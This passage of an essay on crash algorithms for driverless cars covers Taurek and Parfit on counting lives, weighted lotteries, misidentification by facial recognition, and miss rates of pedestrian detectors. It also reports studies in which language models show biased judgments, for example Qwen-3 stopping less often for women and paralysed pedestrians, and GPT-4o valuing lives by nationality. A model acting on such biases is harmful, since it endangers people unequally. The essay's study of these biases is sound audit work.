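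A designer can meet much of this complaint by choosing what the harm estimate includes. Geisslinger and colleagues' formula distinguishes people inside vehicles from people outside them but has no input for helmets, so it would estimate the same harm for both riders in otherwise identical collisions. An estimate can leave out precautions that distinguish two people in the same position on the road, but it can't leave out all protection. If it treated a driver behind an airbag like a pedestrian, the car would lose the main reason for steering away from pedestrians.

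In 1,000 such crashes, cars that always hit the helmeted rider would kill about 350 people, and cars that ignored helmets and hit either rider equally often would kill about 425. The extra 75 deaths are a serious loss if such crashes are common. But Leben answers the worry about incentives by arguing that they are extremely rare, and if he is right, being fair to careful riders would also cause few extra deaths.

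## Counting lives or drawing lots

Goodall's case involves a choice between two riders. When a car must hit either one person or several, designers who ignore identity still have to decide whether it should spare the larger group. The German ethics commission accepts that general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable. John Taurek, however, thought that numbers alone give us no reason to prefer either side, and if he was right, an impartial car could just as well choose by tossing a coin.

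### Taurek's coin toss and Parfit's reply

Taurek's "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) discusses a shortage of medicine. As Lawlor describes the case in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, David needs all of a drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. As with the swimmers, Taurek would toss a coin, because he thinks this best expresses equal concern for each person. The philosopher John Sanders says the coin stands for any procedure that recognises that each person has the same amount to lose, and he applies the reasoning to one person against ten billion.

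Taurek argues that if the choice were David's, David could save himself and let the five die without doing wrong, and infers that a stranger holding the drug may also save David. Taurek also argues that the five deaths would be no greater a loss than David's, because nobody would lose more than one life.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David may put himself first, but that this doesn't permit a rescuer with nothing at stake to put David first. Similarly, most of us think a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, because the arm is his. It doesn't follow that we may save his arm rather than the stranger's life when we would lose nothing either way. A driverless vehicle with nobody inside is in the rescuer's position.

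Parfit also defends adding up losses. He argues that someone who has fifty headaches suffers more than someone who has one, even if the fifty never occur together. Likewise, fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total as one person who has all fifty, even though none of them feels the whole sum.

Taurek's last complaint was that saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for everyone. Parfit answered: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." This doesn't prove that we should save the five, since a rule requiring unanimous agreement also counts each person once and wouldn't favour them. But Parfit's other replies leave Taurek with little reason to ignore four extra deaths. Parfit grants that equal chances are worth something but thinks the extra lives outweigh them. David is unlucky to have the losing claim, but a coin toss could only shift that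 bad luck to other people.

### The tie-breaking argument

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the larger group without adding up losses. In Scanlon's theory, from which Barry took his test of reasonable rejection, the only objections that count are those that individuals can make on their own behalf.

Suppose a rescuer can save either David or Eva, and tosses a coin to decide. Now suppose Femi is with Eva, and the rescuer can save either David or both Eva and Femi. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, Femi can complain that she is deciding exactly as she would have without him. On this argument, David's claim balances Eva's, and Femi's claim breaks the tie.

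In *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, Doggett quotes and criticises Scanlon's version of the complaint. Taurek could reply that the coin toss doesn't ignore Femi, because it gives him the same 50% chance as the others. Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that Femi's claim is no stronger than David's by itself and tips the balance only in combination with Eva's. Otsuka's objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to avoid adding claims together, but it doesn't help Taurek much if Parfit is right that adding them is legitimate.

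### Broome's lotteries

The philosopher John Broome thinks fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, in his view, fairness depends only on how one candidate fares compared with others. Withholding the drug from all six people would therefore be perfectly fair. Broome doesn't recommend this, because there is a separate reason to save lives.

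When people with equal claims can't all have a good, Broome recommends a lottery that gives each an equal chance of it, which satisfies their claims equally in a weaker sense. A lottery between David and Eva achieves this fairness without reducing the number of lives saved. When the choice is between saving one person and saving five, a coin toss saves three people on average instead of five, and Broome thinks that loss outweighs the gain in fairness.

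When people have unequal claims, their chances should also be unequal. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, describes Broome's proposal of a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance depends on the relative strength of their claim. If one person's claim is half as strong as another's, their chances are 1/3 and 2/3. Kauppinen's random choice between Jerry and the sunbather, weighted towards endangering Jerry, is similar. A weighted lottery can also contain a group-based priority rule. If a city halved every offender's chance, exchanging the group labels would change the odds, although offenders would still do better than under a strict ranking that put them last.

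Another kind of weighted lottery takes account of group size. Each of the six people gets one slot on a wheel. If David's slot comes up, he gets the drug. If one of the other five wins, the rescuer can save all five, because each needs only a fifth of the drug. David's chance of being saved is 1/6, and each of the other five has a chance of 5/6.

| Procedure | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Expected survivors |
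| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Spin the wheel | 17% | 83% | 4.33 |
| Save the five | 0% | 100% | 5 |

The main objection is that one spin in six lets five people die to save one. On average, the wheel saves two thirds of a life fewer than always saving the larger group. With *n* people on the larger side and one on the other, the average loss is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) lives, which never reaches one, compared with (*n* − 1)/2 for a coin toss. When *n* is a thousand, the average loss is just under one life with the wheel and 499.5 with the coin.

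A supporter can therefore say that giving the lone person a chance has a limited downside. But David gets nothing from his chance if he loses, and the wheel already gives people unequal chances of being saved. Lawlor denies that we must choose between counting numbers and valuing equal chances. The wheel is one possible compromise, but someone who thinks saving four extra lives matters more than giving David a 50% chance will probably think it matters more than giving him a 17% chance too.

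Equality of outcome may even favour saving the five. Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman argued in 2006 that a rescuer should come as close as possible to an equal division, and that saving five people out of six comes closer than saving one. The second claim depends on how one measures inequality, because the variance is the same in both cases.

Harsanyi's argument for the lowest average risk also supports counting. Someone equally likely to be any of the six would have an 83% chance of survival if the rescuer always saved the five, 72% with the wheel and 50% with the coin. The argument is weaker if the same people are usually alone. A cyclist who often rides beside full buses would repeatedly be in the smaller group, and a lottery would give her some protection that counting does not.

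### Random choice for driverless vehicles

The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that programming a car to hit one kind of object rather than another resembles a "targeting algorithm". Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) asked readers about his examples, including a choice between two motorcyclists and one between an SUV and a compact car. Participants preferred leaving the outcome to chance over an informed choice. Readers of a robotics site who choose to answer a poll may not share the views of other road users.

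*Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) argues that machines are well suited to drawing lots. A driver can't find and toss a coin in an emergency, and other people couldn't be sure the toss was honest. Software can draw lots immediately and leave a record for investigators. The draw needs no group labels, so it can't rank people by age or occupation, and a camera that mistakes a bystander for an offender won't change the odds. If everyone has the same chance, the draw also doesn't systematically favour anyone.

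The physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum gives a different reason for random choice. In Orange's *Randomness*, he says its aim is to keep the machine out of "the field of ethical judgement", not to erase harm. He thinks that no calculation can satisfactorily resolve a conflict between lives and that good and bad should remain human concepts.

Bodenschatz and colleagues tested how many people want such draws. In a German laboratory, students earned an average of €8.70 for a dull task. Some of them then had to cancel either one stranger's pay or two strangers' pay, or let a computer choose with equal odds. When the loss was hypothetical, 34.6% of 52 people let the computer choose, compared with 46% of 50 when it was real. The groups are too small to show that real consequences caused the difference, but a large minority in each let the computer choose.

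In a later survey, 389 Americans considered an empty driverless car that had to kill either one pedestrian or two. Most (67.6%) wanted it to kill the one, and 30.6% wanted a random draw. Another 372 people were asked which of two patients should get a specialist's help. One was 50 years old with a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85% chance. In this case, 51.1% chose a draw. A random draw may be more attractive when neither option is clearly better, although the cases also differed in other ways.

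People can't express a preference for drawing lots if researchers don't offer that option. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had 189 people drive a car in virtual reality. With one person in one lane and two or six in the other, only 7 participants steered at the larger group. This is strong evidence that people spare the larger group when they have to choose a side, but it doesn't show how many would have preferred to draw lots.

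### Avoidable deaths and responsibility

The strongest reason against random choice is that it would kill more people. In 1,000 crashes like the one in the American survey, a car that always hit the lone pedestrian would kill 1,000 people. A car that used the wheel would kill about 1,333, and one that flipped a coin would kill about 1,500.

Bodenschatz and colleagues suggest that even someone who wants to minimise deaths might accept random choice. Such crashes are rare, and if random choice made driverless cars more acceptable, adopting the cars earlier could save more lives than the draws would lose. But their survey doesn't show that random choice would have this effect. Two thirds of the respondents preferred the car to kill one person, and Grinbaum admits that people often find random draws unfair, as with France's system for allocating university places.

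In *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, Scharding (2020) looks for a way to reduce deaths without deciding by numbers alone, because Scharding thinks that deciding that way disrespects the humanity of people in the smaller group. The proposed algorithm would probably kill the smaller group, but not simply because it is smaller. The wheel shares this feature, since each slot represents a person and the larger group is usually spared. Anyone who defends the wheel on these grounds still has to explain to the families of people in the larger group why the car sometimes hits that group.

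A manufacturer that programs a car to draw lots remains responsible for the procedure, even though nobody chose the particular victim. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* points out that a human driver's bad swerve may be a panicked reflex, whereas a car's swerve is predetermined and so more like premeditated injury. A random draw doesn't remove this difference, because someone decides in advance to install it, sets the odds and accepts that it will sometimes kill the larger group.

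Bodenschatz and colleagues examined whether people use draws to avoid a decision. The students knew they would learn whose pay the computer had cancelled, so they couldn't have chosen a draw to stay ignorant. In a separate test, 50% of 72 raters gave the most points for morality to someone who had used the draw, and 45.8% gave the most to someone who had cancelled one person's pay. This shows that many people consider a draw morally respectable. It doesn't show why the students used one, because the raters were different people and didn't have to harm anybody.

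The two proposals also conflict over openness. Bodenschatz and colleagues want a draw that outsiders can check. Grinbaum wants some opacity and thinks apparent randomness is enough if users believe in it. His interviewer, Frédéric Serval, objects that an ordinary program can produce the same "random" sequence on another machine ten days later. A manufacturer could use this repeatability to predict or rig the result, so users' belief would not be enough. A sealed record of each draw would let investigators check it without letting anyone predict it.

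### Drawing lots in the police van

The simplest lottery for the van would choose each manoeuvre with probability one third. Averaging each person's risk over the three manoeuvres gives 5% for the officer, 8% for the bystander and 13.7% for the offender. The software uses no labels, yet the offender's risk is almost three times the officer's. Expected deaths are about 0.27, more than if the van went straight or left.

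Choosing among manoeuvres with equal odds gives people equal chances only in special cases, such as when each manoeuvre would certainly kill one person and spare the others. The result also depends on how the software divides up the options. Planners like the one from Munich generate many possible paths. If the van had 500 paths to the left, 100 to the right and none straight ahead, an equal-odds draw among the paths would send it left five times out of six, and the bystander's risk would be 12.7%.

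A fair lottery therefore has to equalise people's chances. Let *s*, *l* and *r* be the probabilities of going straight, left and right. The risks in percentage points are:

- Officer: 8*s* + 2*l* + 5*r*
- Bystander: 8*s* + 15*l* + *r*
- Offender: 8*s* + 3*l* + 30*r*

The officer's and the offender's risks are equal only if *l* + 25*r* = 0. Probabilities can't be negative, so *l* and *r* must both be zero. The only way to give all three people the same risk is to go straight every time, without drawing lots.

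If a parked lorry blocked the road ahead, no fair lottery would exist. The officer is safer than the offender whether the van goes left or right, so he is safer under any lottery between the two. The van could still use a draw to help whoever is worst off. Going left with a probability of about 71% and right otherwise gives the bystander and the offender a 10.9% risk each and the officer 2.9%. Without a draw, maximin would send the van left and leave the bystander with a 15% risk.

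This draw raises expected deaths from 0.20 to about 0.25, or roughly one extra death in every 21 such brake failures. It lowers the bystander's risk by about 4 percentage points but raises the offender's by 8 and the officer's by 1.

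## How rankings and sensors take in social bias

A wrong label can reverse the choice of a van that ranks people, but it does not affect a van that draws lots with fixed odds. If the software that sorts people into groups makes more mistakes about one community than another, even a widely accepted ranking will protect the two communities unequally. Software that learns from human behaviour or writing how much each person's safety should count can also pick up human prejudices. Sensors may detect some people less well than others, which affects every rule, including those that ignore groups.

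### False matches and wrongful arrests

The best measurements of misidentification come from facial recognition. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police can compare a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm behind these searches, and in December 2025 the government published the Home Office's *Summary* of that evaluation.

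At a lower setting, the tool's false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. This rate is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that still return a match. False matches were particularly common for Black women.

Suppose a police van used a tool with these error rates to pick out wanted people, and that 10 in every 1,000 passers-by were wanted and the tool recognised all 10. It would flag about 10 of every 1,000 white passers-by, nearly all of them correctly, and about 64 of every 1,000 Black passers-by, 54 of them wrongly. A van's cameras would have different error rates from a database search, but the pattern would be similar wherever wanted people are rare and false matches are more common in some groups than others.

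CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States in recent years. In *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, McConvey (2026) reports that a woman who spent six months in jail is suing over a false match, which she alleges North Dakota police treated as sufficient grounds for arrest. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a man who also lost $45,000, and blames careless police work as well as the software. Known cases can't establish the error rate for any group, but they do show that police sometimes act on a match without checking it.

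In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let one of these lawsuits go ahead. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective's department allowed face recognition matches only as leads.

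A detective can spend days checking a lead, but a van with failed brakes has perhaps a second. If an unchecked match is too weak a reason to arrest a man, it also seems too weak a reason to raise his risk of death from 8% to 30%. A defender of ranking could rightly say that the van has to endanger somebody, but it can go straight on without relying on the match.

Weapon-detection software can make similar mistakes. In October 2025 a system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The student was Black, but one case can't show whether these systems make more mistakes about Black people. Finding out would require counting false alarms by group, as the National Physical Laboratory did for facial recognition.

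### A wrong label in the police van

Under a strict ranking with bystanders at the top, the van goes right if its labels are correct, and Bea, the bystander, has a 1% chance of dying. If the software swaps her label with the offender's, the van goes left because that is safest for him. His risk is then 3%, and Bea's rises to 15%.

Suppose the software makes this mistake 5% of the time when the bystander comes from one community and 20% of the time when she comes from another. Her average risk of death is 1 + 14*e* percentage points, where *e* is the error rate, so it is 1.7% in the first community and 3.8% in the second. Bystanders from the second community are more than twice as likely to die, even though the city's rule mentions neither community.

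Under maximin, the van ignores labels and goes straight on, so Bea's risk is 8% whichever community she comes from. That is higher than her risk under the ranking in either case. Someone from the second community who knew she would be the bystander would still prefer the ranking as long as the error rate was below 50%. The mistake also lowers the expected number of deaths, from 0.36 to 0.20, because a correctly labelled van protects Bea by putting the offender at very high risk.

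An innocent person whom the software mistakes for an offender has more to fear from it than Bea does, though. Suppose an innocent man called Gil is standing in the offender's place. If the van correctly labels both Bea and Gil as bystanders and minimises their combined risk, it goes straight, and each has an 8% risk. If it mistakes Gil for an offender, it goes right, and his risk is 30%.

| Person and mistake | Risk with correct labels | Risk after the mistake | Average, 5% errors | Average, 20% errors | Maximin |
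| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bea, confused with a real offender | 1% | 15% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 8% |
| Gil, taken for an offender | 8% | 30% | 9.1% | 12.4% | 8% |

Gil does better under maximin at any error rate above zero. His case may also be more common, since most people on most streets are not wanted for anything. The argument that ranking helps everyone despite its errors therefore works only for people who can be sure that the real offender is present and is someone else.

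A designer could program the van to act on a label only when the software's confidence in it is high. Suppose the software has narrowed the bystander down to one of two people and estimates that its labels are correct with probability *p*. Going right then gives the true bystander a risk of *p* + 30(1 − *p*) percentage points, which is below the 8 points for going straight only if *p* is above about 76%. Requiring that level of confidence would stop the van from going right on a weak match. But this assumes that the software's confidence is equally accurate for everyone, and a face-matching tool that produces over a hundred times as many false matches for one group as for another may well be overconfident about that group.

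### Language models that decide when to stop

Some developers now use general-purpose language models, trained on enormous amounts of human text, to help driverless cars decide what to do. A programmer who sets how much weight a van's software gives each pedestrian knows the value, but nobody writes down the weight a language model gives them. The model may also have learned the habits of human drivers.

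Those habits are not impartial. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research, including a 2015 study by Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, in which drivers yielded less often to Black pedestrians, who waited 32% longer to cross. It also cites studies that found a pedestrian's age, sex, smile or eye contact affects whether drivers stop. A longer wait is unfair in itself, and it can be dangerous if people lose patience and step out.

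Yoldas and colleagues built the FairYield benchmark to look for the same pattern in language models. They started with 23,812 pictures taken from cars, each with one labelled pedestrian. They selected 3,346 in which the pedestrian was near the car and about to cross, and checked that the person stepped out in the next frame. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, described each scene in up to five sentences. The team then deleted references to the pedestrian's sex and dropped scenes whose description implied that the car had to stop, which left 3,157 scenes.

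They then ran what amounts to a swap test. They added a trait, such as sex, religion or disability, to each description, left everything else unchanged, and asked four models whether the car should stop. Using three labels for sex plus the original wording turned the 3,157 scenes into 12,628 versions. The same method produced 44,198 versions for disability.

Qwen-3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was by far the most erratic. It stopped in 92% of scenes when the text didn't mention the pedestrian's sex and in 61% when it said the pedestrian was a woman, a difference of about 980 scenes. When the text described the pedestrian as paralysed, the model stopped in only 10% of scenes.

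The other three models nearly always stopped. Llama 3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and for at least 99.6% of those with any other disability label. Mistral stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men. GPT-4o stopped about half a percentage point less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones. With thousands of scenes, even a gap that small is statistically significant.

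The drop from 92% to 61% overstates Qwen-3's bias against women. The model also stopped less often for men than for people whose sex the text didn't mention, so part of the drop may come from adding an irrelevant remark to the description. But that doesn't explain why it stopped significantly less often for women than for men.

The evidence that these models inherit human bias is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. In a separate test with pictures, the team asked each vision-language model whether the scene required the car to stop, whether the car should stop, and what traits the pedestrian probably had. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classified as fair-skinned and none of those it classified as very dark-skinned, which resembles the American findings. But SPHINX stopped for 20% of the people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as white. Qwen-3-VL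 stopped more often for women than for men, while the text-only Qwen-3 did the reverse.

Yoldas and colleagues say the picture test is less reliable because the scene may influence the answer. For instance, if people whom a model labels "Indian" tend to appear on busier streets, the street could explain the difference. The disagreements between models still matter to a buyer, who can't predict from human studies which pedestrians a particular model will neglect.

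Apart from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, the models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The team chose small models partly because larger ones would be hard to run on a car's onboard computer. None of the models tested is close to the strongest models of late 2026, and GPT-4o's small gaps suggest that more capable models may do better at this task. The tests also used still pictures and text rather than a car on a road. They do show that a model can fail a swap test on an ordinary driving decision that no one thought of as a ranking.

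### Whom language models would save

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 language model configurations on up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas each. Takemoto calculated the strength of each configuration's nine preferences, such as young over old, and measured how far the nine together were from the human average. Larger models were closer to that average, with a tenfold increase in parameters reducing the distance by about 21%. Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, and this difference was larger among small models.

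Takemoto treats closeness to human answers as a sign of better moral judgment. But the human answers include a preference for people of high status, so a model can get closer to them by reproducing that prejudice. A model that ignored age, as German law requires, and matched the public's answers on everything else would be 0.49 away from them, which is the strength of the public's preference for the young. It would look less aligned than a model that copied that preference too. A single distance also can't show which of the nine preferences a larger model has learned.

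The preferences are also easy to shift. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, began each dilemma by telling GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 what kind of person to be, for example a woman, a very religious person or someone with a PhD. Political personas had the largest effect on GPT-4o, which favoured high-status people when told to be conservative and low-status people when told to be progressive. Real conservatives and progressives gave very similar answers to the Moral Machine, so the personas exaggerated the difference between them. A developer who gave a car's software a personality could unintentionally change whom it protects.

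Training on something unrelated can have a similar effect. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of GPT-4o to play economic games selfishly and another to follow a rule it could want everyone to follow. Both copies approved of cars that save the larger number of people. But the selfish copy was less willing to buy such a car when family members were riding in it, while the other copy's answer didn't depend on who was riding.

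The biases also do not always run in the expected direction. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, took 550 sentences about what someone deserves and rewrote each in 26 ways, changing only the pronoun, the name or the person's stated gender. Nine models then classified each version as fair or unfair. Their classifications tended to favour non-binary people and disfavour men. The sentences did not involve life-or-death decisions, but a designer who checked only for bias against women would have missed this pattern.

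In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility function to each model's choices, giving every outcome a numerical value. By their estimate, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. A drone or car that acted on that ratio would apply an extreme weighted ranking by nationality that no legislature had approved.

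There are good reasons to distrust the exchange rate. The models had to pick one outcome, and Bigman and Gray found that people under the same restriction show preferences that most of them drop when they can choose equal treatment. Fernandes and colleagues cite research in which the same model looked biased when choosing from a list and neutral when writing freely, or the reverse. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which models' economic preferences changed with the framing of the question. The exchange rate also depends on how much the number of deaths affects a model's choices. If the model barely distinguishes one death from ten, a slight preference for one nationality is enough to produce a rate of ten to one.

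I therefore don't read the figure as a settled value that GPT-4o applies in every decision. But the objection about forced choices is weaker for a machine than for a survey. When a van's brakes fail, its software has to choose a path, and a slight leaning is enough to decide between two options that are otherwise equal.

### Whom the sensors miss

A van can't give any weight to someone it hasn't detected. Researchers usually test how often this happens by running a pedestrian detector, the software that finds people in camera images, on street scenes where they already know everyone's position. The miss rate is the share of people the detector fails to find.

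Two studies found that pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) tested the 24 best detectors on a standard benchmark and found this in all of them. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight widely used detectors on four sets of images. In the latest version of that paper, the detectors missed 44% of children and 24% of adults on average, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set.

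Size probably explains much of this, since children take up less of the picture and detectors struggle with small objects. To check whether the small number of children in the test, 591 against 19,524 adults, had distorted the result, Li and colleagues removed up to 80% of the adults and found almost the same gap. That rules out the imbalance in the test as the cause, but it doesn't show whether training the detectors on more pictures of children would improve them.

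In daylight, detectors miss men and women at similar rates. Brandão found no significant gap, and in Li and colleagues' daytime images the detectors missed about 17% of both. At night they missed 33% of men and 37% of women, and the gap was significant for six of the eight detectors. They also missed 63% of children at night, compared with 38% of adults, but only about 70 children appeared in those images.

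The evidence on skin tone has changed the most. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) had people sort pedestrians in an American set of driving images into lighter and darker skin types. The detectors they trained were consistently 4 to 10% less precise for people with darker skin. But their main test included only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. They calculated that confirming a gap of five percentage points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people, and they knew of no academic set of driving images that large.

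Li and colleagues reused 3,513 of the same team's skin-tone labels and at first reported a similar result. They found that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often, with a larger gap at night, and titled the original version of their paper after this finding. In the revised version, renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average miss rates are nearly equal, at 30.2% for lighter skin and 29.7% for darker skin. Three detectors showed a significant difference, missing lighter-skinned people more often by 2 to 4 percentage points.

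Both versions used the same eight detectors and skin-tone labels, so the change presumably comes from how the team ran or analysed the tests. Despite the correction, the earlier claim remains in King's College London's headline, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*.

The revised result doesn't prove that detectors work equally well for all skin tones either. By my rough calculation, with 789 darker-skinned people in the test, chance alone could create or hide a difference in miss rates of nearly four percentage points for a detector that misses 30% of pedestrians, and about two points for one that misses 5%. A gap of ten points now looks unlikely for these detectors, but a gap of two or three could still exist in either direction.

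Researchers can run larger tests when they don't have to judge people's traits by eye. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) used software to classify the poses of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Detectors had more trouble with people whose legs were together, whose arms were straight or who stood side-on to the car. The side-on result is worrying because people crossing in front of a car usually appear that way. People were also harder to detect when their legs and feet were hidden than when their head or upper body was, so a parked car is a particular danger to the people behind it.

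A detector that works equally well for every group in the same conditions can still protect groups unequally, because some groups walk in the dark more than others. *An exploration of pedestrian fatalities by race in the United States* finds that, among deaths from 2012 to 2017, Black and Native American pedestrians were significantly more likely than white ones to have been killed in darkness. In Li and colleagues' tests, the miss rate for adults was 19% by day and 38% at night. Suppose those rates apply regardless of skin colour, and one group does 40% of its walking after dark while another does 20%. The detector would miss about 27% of the first group and 23% of the second.

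These percentages don't measure the chance that a real car will hit someone. A car takes many pictures every second, and most driverless cars also have radar or laser sensors that don't depend on daylight. The detectors in these studies are public research models, some several years old. Manufacturers' systems may be much better, but nobody outside the companies can check this without published results by age, sex and skin tone.

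### What audits can correct

An audit works best on learned weights. FairYield's method needs only a set of descriptions and a way of changing one trait at a time, and a developer can repeat it on every new version of a model. Qwen-3 stopped most often when the text did not give the pedestrian's sex, so one possible remedy is to remove such details before the model decides. This takes some care, because the model that described the scenes included the pedestrian's sex 258 times without being asked. A model that works directly from pictures would need a different remedy, since its input shows the person.

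Safety features can get in the way of an audit. GPT-4o sensibly refused to guess pedestrians' traits from pictures, so Yoldas and colleagues had to leave it out of the picture test. An audit can also need data that the car doesn't. Even if a car ignores skin tone when it drives, testers can't compare its miss rates by skin tone unless someone has labelled the people in the test images. The German ban on weighing personal features applies to the car's decisions, so it isn't a reason not to collect those labels for testing.

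Auditors also have to choose what to measure, and the obvious measure can mislead them. These are three of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |

An auditor who looked only at the gap in miss rates between children and adults would recommend CSP, which misses half of all children. Cascade R-CNN has a wider gap but misses far fewer children and adults. Choosing CSP for its fairness would be levelling down. A better standard would set a maximum miss rate for the worst-detected group and compare gaps only among detectors that meet it.

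Institutions may keep using a system after learning that it is biased. Wilding and Boffey report that British police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a facial recognition system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. A longer list may help the police by including more guilty people. But the innocent people on it are disproportionately women, young people and members of ethnic minorities, and they had no say in the decision.

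The data protection regulator could not object because it didn't know about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was "disappointing" that no one had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, it planned to test the algorithm in early 2026 and asked the police inspectorate to review how forces use the technology. If the regulator and the public had received the test results as soon as they existed, the police would have had to defend their preference openly.

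### What label-blind rules can correct

Wrong labels cannot affect a rule that ignores labels. Maximin sends the van straight on whether the software labels Gil an offender, a bystander or a priest. If engineers write the rule by hand, it also keeps out learned preferences between people, though a language model elsewhere in the van could reintroduce them, for instance if it controls when the van slows down.

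It does not help a person the sensors miss. If the van fails to detect Bea, it compares only the risks to the officer and the offender.

| Rule | Choice and Bea's risk if the van detects her | Choice and Bea's risk if it misses her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest expected deaths | Left, 15% | Left, 15% |
| Maximin | Straight, 8% | Left, 15% |
| Strict ranking, bystanders first | Right, 1% | Left, 15% |

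All three rules send the van left and give her a 15% risk. If the van missed people as often as the detectors in Li and colleagues' tests did on average, maximin would give an adult bystander a 9.7% risk and a child in the same place an 11.1% risk. Under the strict ranking, the risks would be 4.3% for the adult and 7.1% for the child. The real figures should be lower because the van would use more than one image, but the child would be worse off under either rule. A swap test wouldn't detect this, because the error is in the estimated risks, not the labels.

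A partial remedy is to give uncertain detections some weight. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests, Cascade R-CNN missed 10.8% of pedestrians when it reported only detections with at least 75% confidence, and 1.2% when it reported all of them. For another detector, ALFNet, the miss rate fell from 61% to 7%. A car could multiply the risk to a possible child by the probability that the child is there. It would then neither ignore uncertain detections nor treat them all as people, which would make it brake for objects such as lampposts. It could also drive more slowly in the dark, when its detectors miss more people of every group. This would most help the people who walk after dark.

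## Whether a machine should choose between people at all

Driving more slowly in the dark protects pedestrians without anyone having to rank them. Some critics think designers should concentrate on measures like this and stop asking whom a car should hit. Others accept that the choice will sometimes arise but deny that a machine should make it.

### The case against trolley dilemmas

Many of the cases in this debate come from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments. In the best-known one, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) identifies several differences between this case and programming a car. The bystander decides alone and on the spot, whereas many people decide how a car will respond long before any crash. The bystander also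 knows exactly what each choice will do, while programmers can only work with the probabilities of different outcomes.

The third difference concerns responsibility. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls that students often ask whether the bystander would go to jail and teachers usually tell them to set the question aside. Nobody can set it aside after a real crash. When a Google test car hit a bus in 2016, Google accepted partial responsibility and promised to improve its software's predictions of what buses do.

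These are good objections to the Moral Machine, where every outcome was certain. They are weaker against the police van example, which uses probabilities, and against Kauppinen's argument, which is about responsibility.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that the dilemmas can easily happen. A dilemma requires a crash that the car can't avoid and a car that can still choose what to hit. If one part of the car has failed, others may have failed too, and it may not be able to steer. If a pedestrian steps in front of a working car at low speed, the car may have time to choose, but the passenger risks injury while the pedestrian risks death. At a speed that would kill the passenger, there is probably no time to choose. Rebecca Davnall, whose argument Nyholm reports, adds that if the brakes work, braking hard is always better than swerving.

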